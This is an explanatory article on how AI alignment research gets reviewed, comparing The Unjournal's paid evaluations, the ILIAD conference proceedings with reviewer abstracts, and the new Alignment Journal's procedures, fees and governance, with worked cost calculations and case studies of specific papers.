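Authors submit some papers, and the team finds others by searching forums and working-paper archives or hears of them from outside researchers. According to The Unjournal's *Project submission, selection and prioritization*, more than one team member must support a paper before it goes forward. The team also considers why the paper matters and which claims need checking, and tries to tell the evaluators this before they start. This largely separates the two judgements that Shah distinguished, since the team decides whether a paper is important and the evaluators can concentrate on whether it is right.

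At first the team evaluated a paper only if its authors agreed. The Unjournal's *"Direct evaluation" track* describes a newer route, in which the team informs the authors but doesn't ask permission. This route covers working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an influential American series, and papers that journals have already published. It also covers other work whose authors are professionally secure, such as tenured professors. If an author is a PhD student, the team normally asks permission and may delay publication. But it will evaluate work without permission if that work clearly influences policy or a lot of funding.

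The main argument for this route is that working papers can shape policy for years before any journal reviews them. Academics also don't have to volunteer, which could make them look rebellious. The Unjournal concedes that some authors may resent the criticism or participate less, and that researchers in some fields release work before they want it judged. That last problem would be serious in alignment because many Alignment Forum posts explore half-formed ideas, as Wentworth noted, whereas economists usually polish a working paper before they post it.

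### Reports and ratings

An evaluation manager looks for two or three evaluators, who can sign their reports or stay anonymous. The Unjournal's *Evaluation manager process* sets the manager's pay at $300 to $500 per project, with up to $200 more for extra work. Evaluators get $200 to $400, including a $100 bonus for promptness, and can also win prizes. According to The Unjournal's *For prospective evaluators*, the organisation temporarily cut its target for average pay from $450 to $350 in August 2025 because of funding concerns.

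Reinstein (2025), in *Inside The Unjournal*, reports that evaluators spend an average of 9.6 hours on an evaluation, with a range of 3 to 32. At that average time, the average payment of $450 comes to about $47 an hour, close to the organisation's target of $50. A $350 payment comes to about $36 an hour, and a newcomer who earns $200 makes about $21 an hour.

The report resembles a good referee's report for a journal, except that the evaluator doesn't recommend accepting or rejecting the paper. The Unjournal's *Guidelines for evaluators* asks evaluators to identify the paper's main claims and judge whether the evidence supports them. Evaluators then give nine ratings.

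Seven ratings are percentiles. They cover overall quality, the evidence for the claims, the methods, the contribution to knowledge and practice, the clarity of the reasoning, openness to replication, and relevance to global priorities. A 70 for methods means the evaluator thinks the paper's methods are better than those of 70% of the serious research they have encountered in the same area over the past three years. For the other two ratings, the evaluator uses a scale of journal standing from 0 to 5 to judge where the paper should be published on merit and to predict where it will be.

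Each rating has a midpoint and a 90% credible interval, the range that the evaluator thinks is 90% likely to contain the true value. For example, a statistician might rate a paper's methods at 70 with an interval of 60 to 80, while someone less sure of the technique might also give a 70 but with an interval of 35 to 90. A reader should put more weight on the statistician's rating because its interval is narrower.

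Anyone can check the predictions about journals once the papers come out, but not the percentiles, because their "true value" is what the evaluator would choose with complete evidence and wisdom. Each evaluator also compares the paper with a different set of papers they have read, although the guidelines ask them to adjust if that set is unusually good or bad. The Unjournal's team admits in *Why these guidelines/metrics?* that its categories are largely ad hoc. Separate ratings still avoid one fault of the December critique-a-thon, where AI-Plans averaged marks for correctness with marks for importance.

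### The authors' reply

The manager sends the reports to the authors without the evaluators' names. The authors have two weeks to reply, and the evaluators can correct any obvious oversight before publication. The manager then summarizes where the evaluators agree and disagree. The reports, ratings, reply and summary go online with permanent identifiers, so other researchers can cite them.

According to The Unjournal's *Evaluation Process*, the whole procedure takes seven to ten weeks once the team has chosen a paper. Evaluators judge one fixed version, and authors don't have to revise it. The team explains in *Mapping evaluation workflow* that it wants to avoid the slow rounds of revision at journals, though authors can improve a paper and ask for another evaluation.

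The team sometimes lets early-career researchers veto the publication of a very negative evaluation. This is considerate, but it could make the published ratings look better than the full set.

### Results and costs

Reinstein's *Unjournal data update* (2025) counted 95 evaluations of 49 papers by October 2025. The following April, The Unjournal's *Do authors update their papers after Unjournal evaluations?* (2026) reported on 57 cases that staff had tracked. Authors had written a formal reply in 16 cases, and staff found clear evidence that five papers had changed substantially in response to the evaluations.

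Five is a small number, but 35 of the papers were too recent or still awaiting assessment. The staff were also judging the effect of their own work. They used a program to compare earlier and later versions of 34 papers, and it found substantial changes in six. Economists often revise working papers anyway, so these changes may have other causes. Even so, the critique-a-thons are not known to have achieved as much.

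In one example The Unjournal gives, GiveWell has granted more than $145 million to water-treatment programmes, strongly influenced by a 2022 analysis that no journal had published. The evaluators found the analysis useful but raised substantial problems with its statistics and cost estimates. Its authors adopted many of their suggestions, and GiveWell said the exchange had strengthened its confidence in chlorination. This is The Unjournal's own account, but it names the paper and the decision, so outsiders can check it.

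Each extra paper costs The Unjournal about $1,560 to evaluate. It estimates that a bare-bones operation handling about 40 papers a year would cost $7,514 a month, or roughly $2,250 a paper. Its normal operations cost $285,780 a year. Salaries take 63% of the budget and evaluation expenses only 20%, so anyone copying the model for alignment should expect to spend more on staff than on referees. Much of the money has come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $565,000 in 2023, according to The Unjournal's *Previous updates*.

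### Ratings without a verdict

Journals reduce their reviewers' opinions to a decision to publish or not, and usually keep the reasons secret, so readers judge a paper by the journal's prestige. The Unjournal's *Open, reliable, and useful evaluation* argues that this signal is noisy, because an editor may have been pushing an agenda, or the author may have chosen a lesser journal to publish before a tenure decision. Public ratings give a policymaker more information, for example that a paper has strong methods but little practical use. They also come sooner. The Unjournal's *Global priorities* says that economists routinely wait two to six years between first presenting a paper and publishing it in a journal.

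Universities hire and promote people for journal publications, so a good evaluation may do little for an author's career. A bad one stays online with the author's name on it, whereas a journal rejection is private. It also makes little sense for academics to seek these ratings until their own university counts them, and no university has much reason to go first.

The Unjournal accepts that its evaluations may do little for authors' careers in the near term. It asks for journal ratings partly so that universities can compare its verdicts with the ones they already use. It also plans a "long game" of building a track record while funders and research organisations use the evaluations for their own decisions. Authors lose little in the meantime, since they can still publish in a journal.

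This is a reasonable answer for an economist with a paper that journals would consider, but it helps less with conceptual alignment research. Saying that a forum post deserves a "top field journal" means little when no such journal exists, and under the guidelines these ratings are less relevant to work not written for academics. An alignment researcher would find the written report more useful than the ratings, especially if a civil servant or funder could read it.

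### AI governance, but probably not alignment

The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), a page for a team discussion that April, lists the five past evaluations closest to the subject. None covers technical alignment research, and only one is directly about AI safety. It evaluates a survey of experts on how companies developing AGI should behave. The other four are about AI and economic growth, existential risk and growth, the returns to science when technology is dangerous, and a forecasting tournament on existential risk.

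Both evaluators of the survey rated it highly, but they doubted that its respondents were representative and pointed out that agreeing with a safety practice in the abstract is different from carrying it out. These warnings are useful to a government citing the survey, and an evaluator can give them without knowing how to train a model.

The organisers of the April discussion wrote that they had tracked AI as a priority for over a year without settling on a strategy. They asked whether to take on technical safety research without duplicating the new Alignment Journal. The Unjournal's *Response Synthesis* (2026), an automatically generated summary of nine replies, reports broad reluctance. David Manheim was "very much opposed to trying to compete on this". Lorenzo Pacchiardi doubted there was a useful niche alongside the journal and the AI conferences. Most of the team preferred the economics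 of AI, especially its effects on work, where they had the expertise and plenty of papers to choose from. Reinstein wondered whether this focus would address the questions that matter most for catastrophic risk. He also thought perhaps nobody was providing fast, credible evaluation of technical safety work outside alignment.

Several people wanted to publish as soon as one evaluation was ready. Pacchiardi suggested booking evaluators before choosing a paper and asking them to spend an hour on a single disputed claim. Manheim proposed reviewing documents that journals don't normally referee, such as the model cards that accompany new models. That would fill a gap, but it is hard to reconcile with his opposition to technical safety work.

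Little had come of this by 5 July 2026. The most recent AI safety entry on The Unjournal's list of evaluations was still the survey, from May 2025, and all the entries for 2026 concerned a review of GiveWell's discount rate.

### The case of “How Well Does RL Scale?”

The discussion also covered a specific candidate. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published *How Well Does RL Scale?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pre-training. They can then use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for solving problems, and can let it "think" for longer when it answers, which uses more inference compute. Ord argued that RL was a very expensive way to turn computing power into ability and that it was nearing its effective limit. An evaluator would have to check four steps:

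- Ord started with two OpenAI graphs of the model o1's scores on a mathematics test. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so he judged by eye that each covered a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain.
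- He took from two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference is worth about as much as 100 times more training. A hundredfold increase in pre-training is roughly what separated each early GPT model from the next.
- Combining these, he doubled three orders of magnitude to six. A GPT-sized improvement would need about a million times more RL.
- Finally, he argued that the cheap gains were over. RL had started as a tiny part of the training bill, but an xAI chart, again without numbers, suggested that it had caught up with pre-training for the model Grok 4. Further large increases would multiply the whole bill.

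Ord's rounded scores imply a gain of 60 points from inference and 33 from RL, a ratio of about 1.8 rather than 2. Three orders of magnitude of inference then match 3 × 60/33 ≈ 5.5 orders of magnitude of RL, or about 280,000 times more compute. That is less than a third of his figure but still an impractical amount, so his conclusion still holds. A later OpenAI chart, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, gives nearly the same slope for RL. His comparison with GPT-5 is weaker evidence, because he had to assume how much extra RL it had received.

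It is harder to judge whether one company's results on one kind of test apply to RL in general. Doing so requires an evaluator who knows how developers train these models, but The Unjournal has mostly recruited economists and other social scientists.

The post attracted more than 50 comments. One of the longest threads was about whether philosophers should be doing this work. Other commenters found weaknesses in the post. One pointed out that the Grok chart had no numbers. Another cited a new paper by Khatri and colleagues, which found that simple RL methods hit a ceiling but that a better recipe improves predictably with scale. A third noted that developers can train later models on the answers that long thinking produces, so a gain from inference may become a gain from training. Ord defended his view that pre-training had also slowed, but agreed that the evidence was disputable. According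 to The Unjournal, by April 2026 no one had yet independently checked the whole numerical chain.

The Unjournal had said in those comments that it was considering an evaluation, and asked whether one would be worthwhile. Six months later, its team was still divided. One member thought the moment had passed, while Uma Kalkar thought newer, conflicting results on RL made a careful review more useful. She suggested a long post separating what researchers had established from what they still disputed.

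Ord replied on 29 April. According to The Unjournal's summary, he welcomed more formal analysis, called his own "very quick", and declined to take part. He also attributed about 60% of the speed of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to more compute and 40% to everything else. If about half of the compute contribution disappears, 70% of the earlier speed remains (30% + 40%), unless something else makes up the difference.

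This is a much milder claim than many readers would take from "effective limit". The authors' reply is meant to bring out such clarifications, but this one reached the public only through a summary marked as internal. Ord now expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, which nobody can check yet.

On 7 June the team had still not decided, and the July list contained no evaluation of the post. Almost 37 weeks had passed since Ord published it, more than three times as long as The Unjournal says it takes to evaluate a paper after choosing it.

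## The ILIAD proceedings, 2024–2025

The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, produced reviewed proceedings for their 2024 meeting and again for 2025. They had plenty of experts around them but no experience of running a review, whereas The Unjournal knows how to run paid reviews but has little expertise in alignment. For the second issue, they promised to pay reviewers. They also had a reviewer of each accepted paper write a short public guide to it, called a reviewer abstract, to print beside the authors' own abstract.

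### Why the organisers wanted proceedings

The first ILIAD ran from 28 August to 3 September 2024 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California. Tickets were free and about 120 people came. ILIAD announced it as an "unconference", where participants could propose and lead their own sessions, but the organisers also arranged some tracks. One was on singular learning theory, which uses geometry and statistics to study how neural networks learn. Another was on agent foundations, which uses decision theory, logic and game theory to study how agents reason and pursue goals. John Wentworth led a track on how the different approaches fit together.

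Much of this is the conceptual work that Shimi had thought conferences served badly. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) wrote that they wanted a reviewed venue for it because researchers doing abstract and long-term work still struggled to attract the best criticism. Machine-learning conferences and companies now produced far more alignment research than the forums did, but most of it dealt with near-term problems suited to experiments. The two organisers thought this focus was partly justified, since researchers now had capable models to test ideas on.

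Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel also recorded the complaints that academics and alignment researchers make about each other. Some academics consider alignment research sloppy and say that alignment researchers repeat existing work, neglect the academic literature, avoid the strongest criticism and lapse into hubris. Some alignment researchers find academia unacceptably slow and too concerned with credentials. They say that academics take small steps, avoid the hard problems, rarely criticise misleading work in public and can't abandon failed approaches. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel saw substantial truth in many of these complaints but thought people often aimed them at the wrong targets.

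They gave no examples, so it is hard to tell how common the faults are. Referees could help with some of these faults. A referee who knows the literature can tell an author that a result is old, and a published review provides some of the open criticism that alignment researchers miss in academia. But reviewing has little effect on which problems people study, and it usually makes publication slower.

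The organisers took encouragement from game theory and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), which they thought had both benefited from an early conference followed by a journal. Several people warned them that proceedings would be an enormous amount of work, but the organisers, who described themselves as stubborn, decided to try a small version.

### The first issue

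Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, which the organisers assigned at random. This guarantees enough reviewers however many papers arrive, and nobody has to persuade outsiders to help. Its weakness is that ILIAD's subjects use quite different mathematics. Suppose 24 authors submit one paper each, six in each of four subjects, and every paper gets two random reviewers from the other 23 authors. The chance that neither reviewer works on the paper's subject is

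(18/23) × (17/22) ≈ 60%.

People often reviewed work outside their expertise, and Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel listed this among the failures. Shimi, Collman and Perret had asked in 2021 whether any alignment researcher can usefully review any other's work. The ILIAD organisers evidently thought not, at least not reliably, though they didn't compare reviews by specialists with reviews by outsiders.

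The ILIAD proceedings team released nine papers in late April 2025, by their count more than eight months after the conference. They called the delay "silly" and wanted to take at most two months in future. They blamed their inexperience and the burden of working on the proceedings when it wasn't their main job.

They also found it harder than expected to apply a consistent standard. Random assignment of reviewers probably made this worse, because a decision theorist and a statistician may look for different things in a paper. If both reports came from reviewers outside the paper's field, the editor also had little basis for correcting them.

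They received enough submissions, which had been their main uncertainty, and judged the overall quality good. In 2021, Ryan's conditions for a journal had included more than 20 great papers a year that other top venues wouldn't take. Nine papers fall well short of that even if all were great, but an untested venue can't expect to attract every suitable paper.

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel described the proceedings as small, with about 25 submissions. If that figure is for the first issue, they accepted about 36% of them, but it may be the number they expected for the second issue.

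### Public papers and private discussion

The second issue accompanied the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, held at Lighthaven from 25 to 29 August. Authors had until about 25 June to submit, and ILIAD planned to invite those with provisionally accepted papers to give a featured talk. The organisers therefore had about two months to get first reports from reviewers.

The organisers designed the process to save researchers' time, which they saw as the scarce resource. They wanted reviewers to get papers that they understood and that interested them, and they didn't want authors to have to answer poor reviews. To save time on formatting, authors could submit in any format, including Microsoft Word. The organisers would convert only the accepted papers for the web, in the style of Distill, a machine-learning journal that had closed.

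They planned for a paper to go through the following steps:

- The organisers post the submission publicly while it is under review. Anyone may send the editor an unsolicited review, and the editor includes it if it is constructive.
- Anonymous reviewers each write a first report.
- The reviewers then see one another's reports and the authors' responses, and discuss the paper privately with the authors and the editor.
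- If the editor accepts the paper, one reviewer writes the reviewer abstract, drawing on the whole discussion. Any of the reviewers may sign it.

On LessWrong, by contrast, the discussion of a post is public, so Shah preferred to give his feedback privately. Under the ILIAD scheme, most of the reviewers' writing could stay informal, and only one of them had to write a few hundred words for the public. However, readers can't check whether those words fairly represent the discussion. Rejected papers don't get a reviewer abstract, so anyone who finds one elsewhere doesn't learn what was wrong with it.

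The organisers also decided against hosting comments, since they couldn't moderate them. A commenter suggested that each paper's page should at least link to any forum discussion. Riedel thought they might let authors add a link, but he didn't want the organisers to decide which discussions deserved readers' time.

Another commenter, Jonas Hallgren, asked whether the organisers would take papers that combined agent foundations with other fields, or that just catalogued the definitions of "agent". Riedel said yes to both. The organisers would generally take a paper if the topic was worth studying and no other venue could review it much better, which ruled out almost all interpretability research. They preferred an imperfect review to none, and reviewers could say in the abstract how unsure they were. For an unusual mix of fields, the organisers might ask the authors to help find qualified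 and reasonably unbiased reviewers. This is practical, but authors aren't well placed to judge who is unbiased about their own work.

The proceedings were not archival, so an author who doubted that ILIAD's approval would impress a hiring committee could still send the paper to a better-known conference. This made submitting less risky. Authors did have to tell the organisers where the work had already appeared, and they couldn't have it under review at another journal at the same time.

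### Two abstracts of the same paper

One of the accepted papers was *Communication & Trust* by Abram Demski, whose research agenda the trio had examined in their second review in 2021. It concerns updateless decision theory (UDT). Roughly, an agent using UDT follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Demski asks whether such an agent would choose to keep using UDT if it could rewrite itself. An agent might want to rewrite itself if, for example, it expected to later break a promise that it now wants to keep.

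Demski's abstract is about 100 words long and mostly places the paper among earlier work, so even a specialist couldn't learn from it what Demski proved. He writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a good decision theory should choose itself, and that Wei Dai proposed UDT in response to Yudkowsky's ideas. He credits other researchers' frameworks with inspiring his approach, which he presents as an improvement on earlier proofs that relied on strong assumptions. He adds that communication between an agent's selves at different moments acts as a "release valve" for pressures that could lead the agent to modify itself.

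Daniel Herrmann, who seems to have led the agent foundations track at the 2024 conference, wrote the reviewer abstract, which is more than four times as long as Demski's. He thought the paper's more significant contribution was perhaps its definition of a *fair* decision problem, which Demski's abstract doesn't mention. A problem is unfair if it penalises a way of deciding for something other than the decisions it leads to. For example, a problem that fines every agent that uses UDT, whatever the agent does, is unfair. If researchers could agree on a definition, they would find it harder to dismiss a problem as unfair just because their favourite theory handles it badly.

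Herrmann also explained the two main theorems. The first is that, in certain fair problems, an agent that uses UDT and trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. The second gives conditions under which this trust is self-fulfilling, so the agent is right to have it.

He then warned that both theorems rely on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. Someone who had read only Demski's abstract would probably expect the opposite, because Demski criticises the earlier proofs for their strong assumptions.

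Herrmann described another limitation using a problem with two copies of an agent, one of which sees red and the other green. Demski's framework treats them like a single agent that might see either colour. This fits theories like UDT, which identify a choice with an abstract calculation that every copy carries out. It fits less well with theories in which agents revise their plans based on what they see, so the framework is of limited use for deciding between the two kinds of theory.

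Demski acknowledges in the paper that his framework suits UDT better than its rivals. Herrmann moved this caveat to where people would see it before deciding whether to read the paper. He also told mathematicians that they might find the proofs anticlimactic, because the paper's contribution is to clarify concepts, but he recommended the paper to readers interested in UDT or in how to evaluate decision theories.

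Aryeh Brill's paper *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence* studies an idealised model with a fixed capacity, which it can allocate to specialised circuits for single tasks or to general ones that help with all of them. The main result in the abstract is that general capabilities emerge abruptly once the model is large enough. Brill's reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, pointed out that nothing in the model "is actually 'learned'" and that it leaves out training, the supply of data and computing power. Saurous added that Brill doesn't explain why so many general circuits suddenly appear, and that it is unclear which parameter values would be realistic. Brill says the study is theoretical, but a reader outside the field could easily take the abrupt jump as a forecast about real AI systems.

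The third paper is John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson's *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). They asked when a very wide neural network with random weights gives nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs, as a random function would. The answer depends on the activation function σ, a nonlinear function that the network applies at each of its units. The condition is

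E[σ(*z*)] = 0, where *z* ~ N(0, 1),

meaning that σ must average zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so it meets the condition only if you subtract that amount.

An anonymous reviewer described this paper as a useful but fairly straightforward extension of known results. The abstract doesn't indicate how much of the result is new. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank Dmitry Vaintrob for pointing out relevant earlier work, so a private reader had already helped with one of the academics' complaints, the neglect of earlier literature. The reviewer then made the paper's relationship to that literature clear to other readers.

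The organisers had asked for 150 to 500 words describing a paper's specific deficiencies without calling it good or bad overall, so that readers could judge for themselves. They worried that requiring authors to accept the text would cause conflict. In April 2026, Riedel and four co-authors, including David Reinstein of The Unjournal, reported in an instalment of *An Alignment Journal* that there had been very little conflict.

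Authors may have found the abstracts fair, or reviewers may have toned them down to get them accepted. The abstracts in these three cases still contained plenty of criticism, but Riedel and his co-authors chose these cases to show the value of the format. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewer abstracts help readers choose papers or understand them better.

### What a paper cost

The editor decided how much to pay each reviewer. According to the Alignment Journal, reviewers received $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for writing the reviewer abstract, up to a maximum of $500 per paper. The organisers promised to pay the same for negative reviews as for positive ones, and unsolicited reviews could also qualify for payment.

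They put the cost of a paper at about $850. They assumed an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each, plus one reviewer abstract:

2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850.

The $300 average assumes half the reviews are excellent. If none were, the cost would be $600 a paper, and if all were, it would be $1,100. The per-paper cost also applies only to accepted papers, since a rejected paper costs $750 in reviews and doesn't need an abstract. If the organisers accepted half the submissions, they would pay for two sets of reviews and one abstract for each paper they published, or 2 × $750 + $100 = $1,600.

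ILIAD's $850 figure covers only payments to reviewers, not the work of its organisers, who had found running the first issue onerous. The Unjournal pays its evaluators similar amounts, but each extra paper costs it about $1,560 because it also pays people to manage the evaluation.

### Prompt reports and slow replies

Reviewers sent their first reports for ODYSSEY promptly but were slower to answer the authors' responses after the conference. Riedel and his co-authors saw this as a possible reason to tie pay to the whole conversation, but admitted they could hardly separate the effect of pay from that of the conference deadlines.

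The deadline and the payment could each explain why reviewers worked faster before the conference. At that point, they had a date to meet and had yet to earn their money. Afterwards, the date had passed and they had already written most of what they expected to be paid for. The deadline seems the more likely cause, because the payment schedule had no bonus for promptness. But the money may have persuaded people to take on a review or to prioritize it.

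A comparison with the slow first issue wouldn't show whether payment speeds up reviews, because the organisers had also changed how they chose reviewers. They could learn more by giving all reviewers the same deadline and offering payment to a random half.

By April 2026, more than seven months after the conference, the organisers had neither paid the reviewers nor surveyed them about the scheme. Any effect the money had on the reviews therefore came from the promise of payment. Paying late is a poor way to keep reviewers, and a survey could have shown whether the offer had influenced them at all.

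Riedel and his co-authors did not report how many papers the organisers received or accepted for the second issue, or how long papers took to go from submission to publication. A March 2026 copy of the conference homepage in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* links to the submissions, but without submission and publication dates, outsiders can't tell whether the organisers met their two-month target.

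The third conference was planned for August 2026, with 150 to 200 people. ILIAD didn't mention proceedings when it announced the conference. By then Riedel was helping to set up the Alignment Journal, which grew out of the earlier proceedings.

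## The Alignment Journal, 2026

The founders of the Alignment Journal set out to build a permanent venue around ILIAD's two experiments, paid reviews and reviewer abstracts. They announced the journal early in 2026, described its procedures in April, and in September named the editors and began inviting papers. On 22 October, the journal announced that anyone could submit. Its homepage then listed four papers under review and none published, so most of what follows describes a design that few authors have tried.

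### From preprint to reviewer

Authors must first post their paper, under their own names, on one of five preprint servers: arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. Readers can therefore see a paper while it is under review, which addresses one of the worries raised in 2021, that a journal's slow reviewing would delay access. The Alignment Journal makes an exception for any type of paper that the appropriate server refuses, which matters for surveys and position papers because arXiv now restricts them. The author explains the problem in a note to the editor.

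A senior editor usually recruits and supervises an action editor, who leads the review. The editors can reject a paper without sending it to reviewers (a desk rejection). They plan to use AI tools to find errors at this stage, though Riedel expected that they could turn away bad submissions by hand at first.

Papers that pass this stage are listed on the journal's homepage, where any researcher can volunteer to review one or nominate somebody else. The editors then assess the volunteers' expertise as they would anyone's. *SciPost Physics*, a fairly new and successful journal, has a similar public list. The founders hope to attract readers who are interested in a particular paper, as forums do well, and have an editor choose among them. Some volunteers will be the author's friends or rivals, but the founders think this bias is probably much smaller than when authors suggest their own reviewers.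 The journal also allows authors to suggest reviewers, though editors will normally invite at most one person from an author's list.

The public list also lets outsiders notice when a paper enters review but is never published. The Alignment Journal acknowledges that this may deter authors, especially those from fields where rejection is private. Its founders had heard mixed but mostly favourable opinions, and pointed out that several successful machine-learning conferences already make rejections public.

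### Confidential discussion and public names

Reviewers know the authors' names from the preprint but remain anonymous to them. The discussion is confidential and should work like a private forum thread, without an editor having to approve each step. The editor ends it when it is no longer worth people's time.

Reviewers may ask the authors questions before writing a first report. This might have kept Shimi, Collman and Perret from misreading Kokotajlo's post. Reviewers may also use AI tools, but a tentative Alignment Journal policy requires them to disclose this by ticking a box, and everyone in the discussion sees the answer.

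What becomes public depends on the decision. In April the founders proposed the following rules, which they called tentative:

| | If the paper is accepted | If the paper is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' names | Public, unless an editor grants an exception | Confidential |
| The discussion | Confidential | Public if the authors choose |
| The reviewers' assessment | Reviewer abstract, printed with the paper | Reviewers may post their own comments |

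Confidentiality protects junior reviewers, and publishing the names afterwards gives reviewers credit for good work. But the founders admit that a reviewer who wrongly gets a paper rejected stays anonymous. Authors can respond by publishing the discussion, which lets readers judge the objections without knowing who made them. The founders worry that readers might then identify a reviewer from the writing, perhaps using an AI model.

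As at ILIAD, one of the reviewers writes the reviewer abstract, which the journal's homepage now calls a "review summary". The founders considered having editors write it, since they might summarise the whole discussion more neutrally. A reviewer may repeat their first report, because revising it means admitting to a change of mind. The founders chose reviewers partly because the journal doesn't pay its editors, and partly because a reviewer studies the paper more closely than an editor who moderates the discussion.

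Authors who disagree with the reviewer abstract can ask for changes, and the editor will look for wording that both sides can accept. If that fails, the authors can only withdraw the paper. The option to withdraw gives them less power than it seems to, because the paper has already appeared on the public list and outsiders may assume that the reviewers rejected it.

In April the founders had left several policies undecided, including appeals. By September they had decided that the full board of senior editors would hear appeals. That board includes the senior editor who supervised the disputed paper, and the September rules do not require that editor to step aside. Members of a separate advisory board can also agree to act as ombudsmen and hear complaints against the senior or managing editors.

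### Why a journal, and why archival

Conferences dominate machine learning, and the founders knew the format's advantages. A conference brings researchers together, and its deadlines make authors and reviewers work quickly. Its organisers can also recruit reviewers from the people who submit papers, as ILIAD did for its first issue.

The founders still preferred a journal. Alignment research has no other good venue, so an author who missed a conference's yearly deadline would have to wait for the next one, whereas someone who misses NeurIPS can submit to another conference a few months later. Running a conference also takes a lot of work unrelated to reviewing. And the founders wanted many reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, who would not be among the authors submitting papers.

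They also thought that deadlines encourage careless reviews. They hope to get the same speed by paying reviewers to finish early and by setting periodic award deadlines for authors. This may not work, because ILIAD's reviewers slowed down once the conference was over.

The founders want a fairly modest standard for acceptance, so the journal also needs awards, such as an editor's selection or a paper of the year, to mark its best papers. They concede that editors would then hand out most of the prestige, and that authors would find editors' choices harder to understand or appeal against than reviewers' decisions.

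Unlike ILIAD's proceedings, the journal is archival, so its version of a paper is the version of record and the authors can't publish the same work elsewhere. Universities respect archival publications more, and readers looking for a good paper will find it under the journal's name. But authors get the reviewers' help only if they give up the chance to publish in a better-known venue, which is a bigger sacrifice for a PhD student than for a professor.

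Authors can also submit a workshop or conference paper to the journal if they extend it substantially, a policy the editors borrowed from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. New theoretical results may be enough, but adding proofs that the conference version left out is not. This rule seems strange for a journal that wants reviewers to check proofs, since a conference paper whose proofs nobody has checked would benefit from its review.

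### What a review of a 35-page paper would earn

The founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. In April they offered one possible schedule "for concreteness":

pay = *q* × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for the reviewer abstract.

Here *q* is 2 if the review is excellent and 1 otherwise. Appendices don't count as pages, and "early" means before a nominal deadline of four weeks. For a 35-page paper, the base pay is $100 + 35 × $20 = $800, and a reviewer could earn:

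| Review | Calculation | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, at the deadline | $800 | $800 |
| Standard, one week early | $800 + $100 | $900 |
| Excellent, at the deadline | 2 × $800 | $1,600 |
| Excellent, two weeks early, with reviewer abstract | 2 × $800 + $200 + $300 | $2,100 |

The last figure is slightly above the range the founders had in mind. They thought an average of about $3,000 a paper was reasonable, which is exactly what two reviewers earning $900 and $2,100 would cost. That is more than three times what ILIAD's reviewers cost. The founders compare it with the cost of the research itself, which is $50,000 to $200,000 for a typical American paper, including salaries. Because the journal won't charge authors, donors have to cover the full cost of review. Reviewing 50 papers a year at $3,000 each would cost $150,000 before anyone's salary.

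The schedule pays more for quality than for speed on long papers, but not on short ones. A standard review of the 35-page paper, finished three weeks early, earns $1,100, while an excellent review finished at the deadline earns $1,600. For a ten-page paper, the base pay is only $300 and both reviews earn $600, so a reviewer motivated only by money would rush it.

Leaving out appendices is a problem for theoretical work, because authors often put their proofs there. A reviewer who checks 30 pages of proofs in an appendix would earn no more for it unless the editor called the review excellent. The founders mention long appendices as a special case and suggest guidelines on a paper's "effective page length", which could fix this.

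The Alignment Journal seems to have kept at least part of the payment schedule. In October it promised on its homepage to pay reviewers, "with a bonus for being early", but it gave no amounts. It has not made public whether it adopted the page rate, the doubling for excellence or the $300.

### What could go wrong with paying

Paying reviewers can weaken their other motives. Some researchers review because they feel they owe it to their field, and they may feel this less once reviewing becomes a badly paid job. The founders cite blood donation as a familiar example of this risk. They also fear that other academics will find the payments odd and see them as one more way for researchers to pocket philanthropists' money.

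If an excellent review earns double pay, somebody has to decide which reviews are excellent. If the editor decides, reviewers may resent the decision or suspect that the editor preferred a favourable report. The editor may also be generous to friends, which is hard to avoid in a small field. The founders considered letting reviewers judge one another's reports and dividing a fixed sum accordingly. This would take the decision away from the editor, but reviewers may also be generous to their friends.

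The fee schedule creates another conflict of interest. Only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract, so a reviewer who hopes to write one earns $300 more if the paper is accepted. The sum is small compared with the rest of the fee, and the editor makes the decision, but the journal could easily remove the conflict by also paying for short summaries of rejected papers, even if only their authors saw them.

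Some of the best reviewers can't accept the reviewing fee. Most people who work for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute or the American national laboratories are not allowed to take it, and nor are many foreign graduate students on education visas. The journal planned to let these reviewers direct their fee to a charity, but the founders admit this is a much weaker incentive. They also considered paying for travel instead, but found that American tax and visa rules generally treat travel funding as pay if it depends on work.

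The founders call the payments an experiment and say they will change or scrap them if they do harm. To learn whether paying reviewers helps, they would need a comparison group, such as reviewers who can't accept money or papers whose reviewers are paid at a different rate. The journal will have few papers at first, so even a large effect could be hard to detect.

### Who runs and funds it

Eight senior editors have authority over all scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents. Ryan had wanted several sympathetic tenured professors among the editors before a journal started, and the board partly meets this condition. The senior editors decide policy by consensus until the journal adopts a formal governance system.

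Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations and strategy. They prepare policies for the board and defer to it on scholarly questions. Their work should eventually pass to permanent staff and an editor-in-chief.

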